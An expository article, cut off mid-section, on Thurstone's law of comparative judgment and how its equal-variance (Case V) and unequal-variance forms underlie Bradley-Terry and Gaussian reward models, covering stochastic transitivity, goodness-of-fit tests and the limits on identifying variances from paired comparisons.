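# Thurstonian Scaling with Unequal Variances as a Basis for Reward Models

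## What did Thurstone propose, and how did it become a reward model?

The law of comparative judgment is a mathematical model of how people choose between two things. The American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published it in 1927 as a way to measure qualities that instruments can't, such as the excellence of handwriting or the seriousness of a crime. With enough judgments of the form "this one is better than that one", he could place every item on a common numerical scale.

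Developers now use the same kind of data to train chatbots. They ask people which of two answers they prefer and use the replies to build a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. These scores then guide the training or selection of the language model's outputs. Most reward models use a close relative of the simplest version of Thurstone's law, in which every item has the same spread of felt values. Some newer ones use a fuller version of the law and output both a mean and a variance for each answer. Their designers want the variance to measure how much people disagree about the answer. Psychologists have long asked whether comparisons can provide such a measure.

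### The law itself

A person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different days will sometimes reverse their judgment. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from this inconsistency. He supposed that each time someone looks at an item, it evokes a momentary value that varies from one occasion to the next. He called this the "discriminal process" and declined to say whether it was mental or physiological, because the mathematics does not depend on the answer. The modern term is latent utility, the unobserved value an item has for a judge at the moment of judging.

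Over many occasions, the latent utilities of one item form a normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean, μ, marks its centre and the standard deviation, σ, gives its width, and these two numbers describe it completely. About two thirds of the values fall within one σ of the mean. Thurstone called σ the "discriminal dispersion". Its square is the item-specific variance, which may differ from item to item. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone (1927) suggested that a beautiful handwriting specimen in an unusual style, or in German script, would probably draw more variable judgments than an ordinary one.

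A comparison then works as follows. The judge looks at items i and j, each item evokes a value from its own curve, and the judge picks the item with the larger value. The item with the higher mean usually wins. But where the curves overlap, a low draw from the better item sometimes meets a high draw from the worse one, and the verdict reverses. The difference between the two draws also follows a normal curve, with mean μi − μj. The probability that i wins is the share of that curve lying above zero:

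P(i beats j) = Φ((μi − μj) / √(σi² + σj² − 2ρσiσj))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z, so Φ(0) = 0.50, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(2) = 0.98. The correlation between the two fluctuations is ρ, which is positive if the judge tends to overrate both items at the same time and negative if the judge tends to overrate one while underrating the other.

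The probability therefore depends on the gap between the means divided by the combined spread. Thurstone drew a consequence from this in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, which is that differences noticed equally often need not be equal in size. For example, specimens A, B and C might have standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, with B one unit above A and C 1.5 units above B. With no correlation, the law predicts that 71% of judgments will favour B over A and 71% will favour C over B, although the second gap is 50% larger. Anyone who assumed equal spreads would wrongly conclude that the two gaps were equal.

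### Five cases

In its full form, the law can't be used for measurement because it has too many unknowns. Comparing n items in pairs gives n(n − 1)/2 observed proportions, but each item has an unknown mean and an unknown spread. If each pair also has its own correlation, there are as many unknown correlations as proportions, so adding items never provides enough data to estimate everything. Thurstone responded by listing five cases that simplify the law by making assumptions.

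| Case | Whose judgments | Assumption it adds | P(i beats j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One observer, many repetitions | One correlation ρ for all pairs | Φ((μi − μj) / √(σi² + σj² − 2ρσiσj)) |
| II | Many observers, one judgment each per pair | Latent utilities are normal across the group | Same as Case I |
| III | Either | ρ = 0 | Φ((μi − μj) / √(σi² + σj²)) |
| IV | Either | Spreads differ only moderately | About Φ(√2(μi − μj) / (σi + σj)) |
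| V | Either | All spreads equal σ | Φ((μi − μj) / (σ√2)) |

The scale has no natural zero and no natural unit, so Thurstone took one item's mean as the zero and the same item's spread as the unit. That leaves 2(n − 1) unknown means and spreads, plus the correlation in Cases I and II. Five items are then the fewest that will do: they give nine unknowns and ten proportions. Case III drops the correlation and needs only four items, with six unknowns against six proportions. At ten items, by the count in *Psychophysical Analysis*, there are 18 unknowns and 45 proportions. (The count is only a first check, since having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution.)

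Thurstone identified two opposing effects on the correlation. A judge in a generous mood will overrate both specimens, which raises the correlation. Contrast lowers it, because an unusually fine specimen makes the other look worse. He expected contrast to be slight for complicated things like handwriting or children's drawings, and thought it safe to assume a zero correlation for them.

Thurstone also simplified the equation to reduce the work of calculation. He used printed probability tables, and he described the arithmetic for a large scale under the full equation as "almost prohibitive". Case III still has a square root with two unknowns inside it. Case IV replaces the root with 0.707(σi + σj), which makes the equation linear and practical to solve by hand. The approximation is off by only about 2% even when one spread is one and a half times the other, the limit he suggested.

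Case V makes the strongest simplification, giving every item the same spread. Thurstone considered it good enough for "rather coarse scaling", but warned that nobody should assume equal spreads without an experimental test, and predicted that Case IV would prove the most useful. Yet *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (Thurstone, 1928) soon used Case V for a survey of 239 students' preferences among 21 nationalities. His research assistant Annette McBroom carried out all the calculations. Even with Case V, he ruled out a least-squares solution using all the proportions at once, because it meant solving twenty equations in twenty unknowns. A computer now does that in well under a second, so of the two original reasons for Case V, only the shortage of information relative to unknowns remains.

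### One judge or many

Thurstone interpreted the spread, σ, in two ways. In Case I, one observer compares the same pair hundreds of times, and σ describes how much that person's impression of an item varies. In Case II, many people compare the pair once each, and σ also includes lasting differences between people, whose individual opinions may not vary at all.

Thurstone acknowledged that moving from the first reading to the second was difficult. He could define the scale so that a single observer's curve was normal, but he had to assume normality for a group, and he thought that assumption safe only if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the items.

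Thurstone (1927), in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, applied the model to a group of people, although he called the step from one observer to many "a weak point in the argument". He asked 266 students at the University of Chicago which of two offences was more serious, for all 171 pairs of 19 offences. The model still predicted their answers well. For example, seduction had a scale value of 2.273 and a spread of 0.438, and forgery had a value of 1.562 and a spread of 0.613. Dividing the gap of 0.711 by the combined spread of 0.753 gives 0.94, and Φ(0.94) = 0.83, so the model predicted that 83% of students would judge seduction more serious. The actual figure was 82%. Predictions for some other pairs were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9.

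This is a respectable fit for a model with unequal spreads. But the formula is the same for either kind of spread, so we cannot tell from the fit which kind the students' votes contained. This ambiguity affects how we can interpret a fitted variance.

### From a proportion to a distance

Case V is simple enough to work by hand. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities in pairs, choosing where they would rather spend a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the undecided equally gives London 199 of 303, or 65.7%.

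The inverse of Φ converts the 65.7% into a distance. 65.7% of the normal curve lies below z = 0.404, so London lies 0.404 above Paris. The unit is the standard deviation of the difference between the two latent utilities. Multiplying by √2 gives 0.57, which is the same distance measured in standard deviations of a single item. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) notes that both conventions are in use. Two analyses of the same data can therefore report numbers that differ by a factor of 1.41 only because they use different units.

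With more than two items, the distances have to fit together on one line. The same calculation puts Paris 0.581 above Stockholm and London 1.064 above Stockholm, but adding London's distance above Paris to Paris's distance above Stockholm gives 0.404 + 0.581 = 0.985. A small discrepancy like this is expected with 303 opinions, even if Case V were exactly true. A statistical fit finds the six scale values that best reconcile all fifteen pairs. Cattelan's fit sets Stockholm at 0 by convention and gives 0.561 for Paris and 0.982 for London. These values imply a probability of Φ(0.982 − 0.561) = 0.66 that London is preferred to Paris, in line with the raw 65.7%.

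### The logistic version

Most later work swapped the normal curve for a similar one. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the resulting model for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to the history that Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, compiled. It now carries the rediscoverers' names. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a strength r and sets

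P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ri − rj))

The function on the right is the logistic curve, usually written σ(ri − rj), which gives the letter σ a second meaning. Thurstone's approach leads to this formula if the latent utilities fluctuate independently and follow Gumbel distributions, which are slightly lopsided bell curves, with the same width for all items. The difference between two utilities then follows the logistic distribution. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) presents both derivations. Fluctuations of equal width give Thurstone's model if they are normal and the Bradley-Terry model if they are Gumbel. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore the logistic counterpart of Case V and shares its assumption of equal spreads.

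Replacing the normal curve with the logistic curve has little effect by itself. For London against Paris, the difference in r is ln(199/104) = 0.65 under the logistic curve, or 0.36 after rescaling to give the two curves equal variance. The normal curve gives 0.40. Tsukida and Gupta note that the logistic curve generally gives somewhat smaller distances for proportions near one half and somewhat larger ones for proportions near 0 or 1. Hamilton and colleagues write that the two fitted models are "usually very similar" in practice.

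### Training a reward model

A language model first learns to predict text, and then to imitate good answers that people have written. After those two stages it is capable but often unhelpful or unsafe. The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One replied "Jacob Zuma", and the annotator preferred the other's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

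The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. What remains turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them for one well-known model of modest size), and a new output layer, or "head", combines the list into a single score r. Training shows the network one compared pair after another and adjusts it to reduce the loss

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

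If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the adjustment raises its score relative to the other answer's. Minimising this loss is equivalent to fitting the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

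Reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item than Thurstone had. His 266 judges compared each of 19 offences with the other 18. In reward modelling, as Sun and colleagues stress, an answer is typically compared with only one other answer, once, so N answers yield only N/2 comparisons. That is too few to estimate a separate scale value for each answer. The network instead learns a function from an answer's content to its score, so evidence about one answer also informs the scores of similar answers, and the network can score answers that have never been compared.

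Sun and colleagues also explain that, on the usual interpretation, each annotator has a fixed personal bias towards or against each answer, and randomness enters when the developer draws an annotator from the population. This is Thurstone's second reading, in which many people each judge once. Sun and colleagues add that one can derive the same model from a different source of randomness.

### A second output for the variance

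When several annotators judge the same pair of answers, they often split. Developers have commonly reduced the votes to a majority label, which discards the split. The alternative is a soft label, the share of annotators who preferred one answer. But Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can account for a close vote only by moving the two scores closer together. Such a model can't distinguish an answer that half the annotators love and half hate from a middling one.

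A Gaussian reward model adds the missing spread ("Gaussian" is another word for normal). It treats the latent utility of each answer as normal with mean r and standard deviation s, both of which depend on the prompt and the answer. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = Φ((r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²))

This is Case III, letter for letter, including the assumption of zero correlation. Writing z for the fraction inside Φ and c for the soft label, the loss for one pair is

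−[c log Φ(z) + (1 − c) log(1 − Φ(z))]

which is smallest when the predicted probability matches the share of votes. In the version that Fang and colleagues built, one language model feeds two heads, one for the mean and one for the variance, and the second passes through a function that keeps its output positive. They trace the Gaussian form to earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), Zhang and colleagues (2025) and Frick (2025).

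The extra output makes the model more flexible. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the first answer. Bradley-Terry can represent this only as a margin of 0.41. A Gaussian reward model can represent it as two uncontroversial answers of nearly equal quality, with a gap of 0.25 between their means and a variance of 0.5 each. It can also represent it as two highly divisive answers that clearly differ in average quality, with a gap of 1.01 and a variance of 8 each.

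That freedom raises the problem of identifiability. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Fang and colleagues list two changes that comparisons cannot detect, because they leave every choice probability of a Gaussian reward model the same: adding a constant to all the means, and multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Thurstone ruled out both by taking one specimen as his zero and its spread as his unit. Bradley-Terry fixes the unit by fixing the width of the fluctuations, so only the added constant remains free. A Gaussian reward model trained on comparisons alone fixes neither the zero nor the unit unless its designers add a constraint. Two training runs could therefore give the same answer variances of 1 and 4 and still describe exactly the same preferences, provided that all the means in the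 second run are twice those in the first and all the variances are four times as large.

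## When does the equal-variance assumption fail, and can the data show it?

The equal-variance assumption in Case V and the Bradley-Terry model is doubtful when some items are more ambiguous or divisive than others. For example, almost all annotators will react the same way to a correct answer about the boiling point of water, but a blunt answer about a political dispute may please some and annoy others.

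Spreads can also differ because of how developers collect their data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. In one widely used data set, half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and the other half record which was more harmless. When a developer merges the two halves, a detailed answer to a dangerous request has a large spread because its value is high under the helpfulness instruction and low under the harmlessness instruction. A good soup recipe has a smaller spread because its value is high under both.

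### Three items with unequal spreads

Suppose items A, B and C have means of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.2 and 0.2. A could be the blunt political answer, and B and C two bland ones.

Case III gives the choice probabilities. A and B have a gap of 0.5 and a combined spread of √(9 + 0.04) = 3.01, so A beats B with probability Φ(0.166) = 0.566. B and C also have a gap of 0.5, but their combined spread is only 0.28, so B beats C with probability Φ(1.768) = 0.961. A and C have a gap of 1.0 and a combined spread of 3.01, so A beats C with probability Φ(0.333) = 0.630.

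Suppose an analyst knows only the first two probabilities and assumes Case V. The analyst converts them into distances of 0.166 and 1.768, adds these to get 1.934, and predicts that A will beat C with probability 0.973. The true probability is 0.630. The error comes from the first comparison. The choice between A and B is close to a coin toss because A's fluctuations are much larger than the gap between the two items, but under Case V a near coin toss can only mean that the items are nearly equal.

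The example is extreme, since A's variance is 225 times B's. Milder cases are much harder to detect, as the calculations below show.

### Stochastic transitivity

If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, we would expect most to prefer A to C. Choice theorists call this kind of regularity stochastic transitivity, and they distinguish three strengths of it. When A beats B and B beats C, each with probability of at least one half, each strength sets a different minimum for the probability that A beats C.

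| Condition | P(A beats C) must be at least | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | Holds: 0.630 is above 0.5 |
| Moderate | The smaller of the other two probabilities | Holds: 0.630 is above 0.566 |
| Strong | The larger of the other two probabilities | Fails: 0.630 is below 0.961 |

Case V implies the strong condition. Under Case V, the distance from A to C is the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. Neither distance is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the larger one. Probability rises with distance, so the probability of choosing A over C is also at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. The same argument applies to any model that turns score differences into probabilities through one fixed rising curve, including the Bradley-Terry model.

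Case III guarantees only the moderate condition. To show that this condition holds, let s_AB be the combined spread √(σA² + σB²), and define s_BC and s_AC in the same way. Let m be the smaller of the two standardised gaps, (μA − μB)/s_AB and (μB − μC)/s_BC. Then μA − μB is at least m × s_AB and μB − μC is at least m × s_BC, so μA − μC is at least m × (s_AB + s_BC). Since s_AB + s_BC is at least σA + σC, which is at least √(σA² + σC²), or s_AC, the difference μA − μC is at least m × s_AC. The standardised gap between A and C is therefore at least m.

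Therefore, no choice of means could make Case V produce the three probabilities in the example, and an analyst with good estimates of those probabilities could reject Case V without fitting a model. Reasoning in the other direction is much harder, for two reasons.

Strong transitivity often holds even when the spreads are unequal. In the previous section's handwriting example, the better specimen in each neighbouring pair won 71% of the time. Under Case III, the best specimen beats the worst 84.5% of the time, which is above 71% and only about two points below the 86.6% expected under Case V.

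A failure of the strong condition also doesn't prove that the spreads are unequal. The proof for Case III relies only on the fact that s_AC can't exceed s_AB + s_BC. This inequality holds for the standard deviations of differences even when the fluctuations are correlated, so equal spreads with unequal correlations can also break the strong condition while satisfying the moderate one.

### Which item comes out on top?

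A has the highest mean and beats both B and C more often than not. But B has the highest average win rate, 70%, because it almost always beats C and loses only narrowly to A. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average (56.6% against B and 63.0% against C), and C wins 20%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 shows that Bradley-Terry training ranks items by average win rate, which is equivalent to the voting rule called the Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each item any score. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For the Bradley-Terry loss, this happens exactly when each item's total of predicted wins equals its total of actual wins. A higher score means a higher total of predicted wins, so the scores must follow the order of the actual totals. The theorem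 also allows a penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged. Sports statisticians knew another form of this result. Butler (1997), in *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression*, notes that Bradley-Terry strengths rank the teams in a round-robin tournament by their number of wins.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the three probabilities in the example gives scores of 1.22 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that A beats B only 42.5% of the time, but the true figure is 56.6%. The other two probabilities are also each off by 14 percentage points. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

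The ranking also depends on the assumption about how pairs are drawn. If the developer never compared B with C, the Bradley-Terry model could match the two remaining probabilities exactly, and it would rank A first with a lead of 0.27 over B. The choice of pairs affects only the precision of the estimates when a model is correct, but it can change the ranking when the model is wrong.

Theorem 3.2 gives a condition under which this problem goes away. Siththaranjan and colleagues split an item's value into its average over the hidden context (its expected utility) and a remainder. If the remainders are independent and have the same distribution for every item, plus a mild technical condition, then Bradley-Terry training ranks the items by expected utility. With identical noise, an item with a higher mean has a better chance against every possible opponent, so it also has a higher average win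 rate. The noise doesn't have to follow the Gumbel distribution behind the Bradley-Terry formula. Normal noise with equal variance, as in Case V, also works. The three-item example doesn't meet the condition.

The ranking can be wrong even when the majority favours the item with the higher mean in every pair, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' Proposition 3.3 shows. In the example, all three majorities agree with the means, but the trained scores still put B above A. Their Proposition 3.5 helps to explain why. An item's Borda count is its percentile among each person's values for all items, averaged over people. A person who loves A therefore counts for no more than one who slightly prefers it to everything else. Much of A's high mean comes from people who love it, and the percentiles discard the strength of their preference.

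No deterministic method that learns from comparisons alone can recover the order of expected utility for all preferences, even with unlimited comparisons (Theorem 3.4). Suppose 60% of annotators value answer X one unit above answer Y, and the other 40% prefer Y. X has the higher average by 0.2 if the minority values Y one unit above X, but Y has the higher average by 3.4 if the minority values Y ten units above X. The vote is 60 to 40 in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a college admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income users to leave out information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Leaving it out is slightly more convenient for the majority but greatly harms the minority.

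Case III appears to avoid this theorem only because it assumes normality. The difference between two normal variables is symmetric about its mean, so under Case III the item with the higher mean always wins the majority, and with enough data we can infer the order of the means from the majorities. But we still can't learn from comparisons how strongly the minority feels. A Gaussian reward model can correct the ranking of A and B in the three-item example, but it would still put X above Y in both versions of the 60–40 vote, because the data are the same in both.

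Putting B first may not be a mistake. A's latent utility falls below C's mean 37% of the time, and a cautious developer might prefer B for that reason. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. My objection is that a developer who trains a Bradley-Terry model adopts the Borda count, usually without deciding to. I would object in much the same way to the other ranking if a developer adopted it by accident.

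### Testing for equal spreads

The classical test of Case V comes from the statistician Frederick Mosteller, in the third of three articles with a shared title. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, first fits the scale values and works out the proportions they imply. The test then measures how far the observed proportions lie from the fitted ones. A gap of five points is more surprising near 95% than near 50%, so Mosteller converts every proportion p into an angle, arcsin √p. In degrees, the sampling variance of this angle is about 821/n for n comparisons, almost whatever the value of p. The statistic is

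χ² = Σ (fitted angle − observed angle)² / (821/n)

A goodness-of-fit test of Case V with k items has (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways in which the data could depart from the model. This is one for three items and zero for two items, where Case V can always fit the single proportion perfectly.

Mosteller illustrated the test with the 1948 season of baseball's American League, in which eight clubs played each other 22 times. The statistic was 14.78 on 21 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a larger value more than 80% of the time. The test therefore did not reject Case V, even though Philadelphia won 18 of its 22 games against St. Louis and the fitted values implied about 14. Case V fitted other baseball seasons suspiciously well, and Mosteller suggested that this was because the data mixed home and away games. A club that wins 75% of its games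 at one ground and 25% at the other has a less variable total than a club with an even chance in every game, so the proportions vary less than the test assumes.

The test has little power in small samples. Mosteller considered three closely matched items, with one pair's true probability 12.5 percentage points away from the value Case V implies from the other two pairs. With 48 comparisons of each pair, the test rejects Case V only 16% of the time, against 5% when Case V is true. By the same formula, an 80% chance of rejection would take about 380 comparisons of each pair.

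Unequal spreads can be even harder to detect, because the estimated means absorb part of their effect. In the second article, Mosteller (1951) showed that when only one item has an unusual spread, a Case V fit misplaces that item but still spaces the others correctly. According to the third article, the chi-square test is unlikely to detect such an item if its mean is near the average of all the means.

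A short calculation suggests that the positions of the other items matter more than the odd item's own. Suppose two ordinary items are a distance d apart on the Case V scale, and the odd item's large spread shrinks its distance from each of them to a fraction f of what it would otherwise be. The distance between the ordinary items is then f × d when measured through the odd item, but d when they are compared directly. The contradiction is (1 − f) × d, which does not depend on the odd item's mean. An average position keeps the odd item from being misplaced, but the contradiction disappears only if the ordinary items are close together.

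The next table applies this to three sets of items. The last column gives the approximate number of independent comparisons per pair needed for an 80% chance of rejecting Case V at the 5% level.

| Items | Third pair under Case V | Third pair in truth | Comparisons of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C as above | 0.973 | 0.630 | 30 |
| The same, but with C's mean raised to 0.45 | 0.634 | 0.573 | 1,500 |
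| Handwriting specimens with spreads of 1, 1.5 and 2.25 | 0.866 | 0.845 | 5,200 |

In the second row, A's standard deviation is still fifteen times that of the others, but almost all of the evidence disappears because B and C are now nearly equal in quality.

Misfit is easier to detect when there are more items. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, study tests of any model that uses a known curve to turn the difference between two scores into a choice probability, which includes both Case V and Bradley-Terry. They measure misfit by the typical gap between the true probabilities and the closest ones the model can produce. If annotators compare every pair k times, the smallest misfit that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of items, and no test can improve on that rate. Detecting a misfit half as large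 therefore takes four times as many items, or four times as many comparisons of each pair. An earlier paper, *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024), develops a test for Bradley-Terry alone.

These results assume that the comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items. But reward-model data typically consist of isolated pairs, and Case V can fit each pair perfectly. A developer can then test for equal variances only by relying on the network's built-in assumption that similar answers deserve similar scores, and a poor fit might mean that the network's assumption is wrong, not that the variances are unequal.

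### When the same people judge many pairs

Mosteller's test also assumes that judgments are independent, but in most experiments one person judges many pairs. Bock (1958), in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons*, showed that the test then tends to accept Case V when it is false. A sample that happens to include many admirers of one item will favour that item in all its comparisons. This shifts the item's scale value but creates little inconsistency between pairs. The observed proportions are therefore more consistent with each other than they would be if the judgments were independent, which can hide a real misfit. Bock derived limits on this effect that make a valid test possible in some cases.

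The Vienna survey of six universities is only weak evidence that the universities have equal spreads. Comparing the observed proportions with the fitted values that Cattelan reports gives a chi-square of about 5.5 on 10 degrees of freedom, so Case V fits closely. The largest gap is for St. Gallen against Stockholm, where the model predicts 62.7% and the observed figure is 59.4%. But the same 303 students judged nearly all of the pairs, which probably makes the scatter smaller than it would be with independent judgments. Splitting the undecided votes equally reduces it further.

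With rankings, the usual chi-square approximation is unreliable because most possible orders never occur in the data. Six items have 720 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Tsai and Yao (2000), in *Testing Thurstonian Case V ranking models using posterior predictive checks*, used a method that fits the model, simulates many new data sets from the fit, and checks whether some feature of the real data would be unusual among them. They simulated rankings that violated Case V, either by giving the items unequal variances or by mixing judges from different populations. They concluded that the checks were useful for finding misfit even when the rankings were sparse.

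### The shape of the noise

Statisticians often remark that the choice between comparison models hardly matters, but the remark applies to linear models, in which the probability depends only on the difference between two scores. In *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, Stern (1990) constructed a family of linear models from gamma distributions. It gives Bradley-Terry at one value of a shape parameter and approaches Case V as that parameter grows without bound. Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, cite Stern's (1992) *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* for the "folklore" that different models predict about equally well.

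From the Vienna results for London against Paris and Paris against Stockholm, Case V predicts that 83.8% of students will prefer London to Stockholm, and Bradley-Terry predicts 83.1%. Even if both predictions were free of error, it would take more than ten thousand students to tell them apart reliably. Mosteller also thought that departures from normality were unimportant for paired comparisons, which he considered fortunate because the test would be very poor at detecting them.

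But none of this shows that unequal spreads are harmless. Every linear model uses one curve for all pairs and so assumes equal spreads. Case V and Bradley-Terry both put B above A in the three-item example, but their agreement doesn't show that the ranking is right, because they share that assumption. Even for linear models, Vojnović and Yun report that the shape of the noise can greatly affect how accurately the scores are estimated when people choose the best of several items.

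### Unequal variances or similar items?

When the data reject Case V, unequal variances may not be the cause. In the first of the three articles, Mosteller (1951) showed that Case V allows nonzero correlations in Thurstone's full equation as long as they are all equal. Similar items are likely to break that condition. Whatever raises a judge's opinion of one also raises the judge's opinion of the other, so their fluctuations largely cancel and even a small difference in quality produces a lopsided vote.

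A 1971 experiment by the psychologists David Rumelhart and James Greeno shows the pattern. They asked 234 students which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. The students judged all 36 pairs drawn from three politicians, three athletes and three film stars. The Bradley-Terry model fitted poorly, while a model that allowed for similarity within each group fitted much better. Case V has nearly the same curve as Bradley-Terry, so it fits no better.

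Similarity explains these results more naturally than item-specific variances do. Under Case III, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two items' variances. For two politicians, 1 and 2, and two athletes, 3 and 4, the within-group pairs therefore have a combined variance of (σ1² + σ2²) + (σ3² + σ4²), and the cross-group pairs 1–3 and 2–4 have the same total. So unequal variances can't make both within-group comparisons sharper than both of these cross-group ones, but similarity easily can. Nine celebrities give 36 proportions, while Case III has only 16 free means and spreads, so the data provide plenty of checks on the model.

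Such a check is impossible with three items because, as the next section shows, an equal-variance model in which B and C fluctuate together gives exactly the same probabilities as the three-item example.

Some data may not fit either explanation. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people gambles in which the prize fell slightly as the chance of winning rose. Some participants tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles had similar odds, but the better odds when the odds were far apart. Their choices could then form a cycle, which violates even weak stochastic transitivity. Later statisticians disputed how many participants did this. If any did, no set of variances and correlations in Thurstone's law could reproduce their choices, because the law always implies at least moderate stochastic transitivity, which is stricter than the weak form.

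For reward models, similarity between answers is a serious alternative explanation for patterns that look like unequal variance. The two answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt and often come from the same language model, so they may share much of their content. An annotator who dislikes that content will mark both down, which correlates their scores, but a Gaussian reward model sets this correlation to zero. Suppose two near-copies differ in one clear error and almost every annotator rejects the faulty one. The model can fit the lopsided vote by giving both answers small variances, even if annotators disagree sharply about the shared content.

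## Which variances can paired comparisons determine?

Paired comparisons fix neither the zero of the scale nor its unit, so they can't measure any item's variance in absolute terms. Cattelan points out that, without a zero, two people can give identical preferences even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all.

Statisticians choose the unit by convention. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025), for example, sets the common variance in Thurstone's model to 1. Extra information about each comparison doesn't determine the unit. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) adds measured features of each comparison to the model, but the weights on those features rescale with the scores, leaving the choices unchanged. Full rankings don't determine it either. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized thurstone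 models for ranking*, proved that if two models of Thurstone's general type agree on the choices from every subset of n items, including the full set, they also agree on all n! rankings.

Paired comparisons can determine at most the ratios between variances, such as one item having four times the variance of another. Whether they determine even those ratios depends on what we assume about the correlations between items.

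### Counting under Case III

Case III makes the most helpful assumption, that all correlations are zero. The table compares Thurstone's count of unknowns, 2n − 2 for n items, with the number of pairs.

| Items | Unknown means and spreads | Observable proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |

We can see what the shortage means for three items by eliminating the means. The inverse of Φ turns each proportion into a standardised gap z, and multiplying z by the pair's combined spread s gives the gap between the two means. The gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C must equal the gap from A to C, so

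z_AB × s_AB + z_BC × s_BC = z_AC × s_AC

This is one equation for two unknown ratios of spreads. In the previous section's three-item example, A had a standard deviation of 3, and B and C had 0.2 each. If we keep A's at 3, the same three proportions also fit standard deviations of 0 for B and 0.285 for C, or 0.281 for B and 0 for C. Under Case III, the data therefore show that A's standard deviation is at least ten times that of either other item, but not which of B and C varies more.

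Four items give three independent equations of this kind for three ratios, and five items give six equations for four ratios. Even then, the ratios may not have a unique solution. If all the means are equal, every proportion is 50%, every z is zero, and every equation becomes 0 = 0 whatever the spreads are. Whether the solution is unique also depends on which pairs are compared. Suppose judges compare five items in all ten pairs and compare a sixth item with only one of the five. That gives eleven proportions for ten unknowns, but the sixth item's mean and spread appear in only one equation, which isn't enough to determine both.

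*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more reliable check than counting, based on the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how sharply the probability of the data falls as the parameters move away from their true values. If it is singular, the parameters can move at least slightly in some direction with almost no effect on this probability.

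The matrix for Case III is singular when all the spreads are equal, however many items there are. To see why, we can start with items that have means m and variances of 1, let the variance rise with quality to 1 + bm, and stretch the scale slightly by changing each mean to m + bm²/4. The gap between items i and j then grows by a factor of 1 + b(mi + mj)/4. Their combined spread grows by almost exactly the same factor, so the standardised gap hardly changes.

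The effect is large in practice. Each of the two sets of items below gives ten proportions, and corresponding proportions differ by at most 0.4 percentage points.

| Item | Mean, equal variances | Variance | Mean, rising variances | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.875 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.469 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.531 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.5 |

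The two models are not exactly equivalent, but Mosteller's test would need more than 100,000 comparisons of each pair to have an 80% chance of rejecting Case V when the second model is true. The same effect explains why the three handwriting specimens in the previous section, whose spreads rose with their quality, needed thousands of comparisons. Even with zero correlations, comparisons can reveal one item with an unusual spread much more easily than a steady rise in spread with quality.

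### Why the correlations matter

If we drop the assumption of zero correlation, the identification problem gets worse, and adding items doesn't solve it, because judges reveal only differences between latent utilities.

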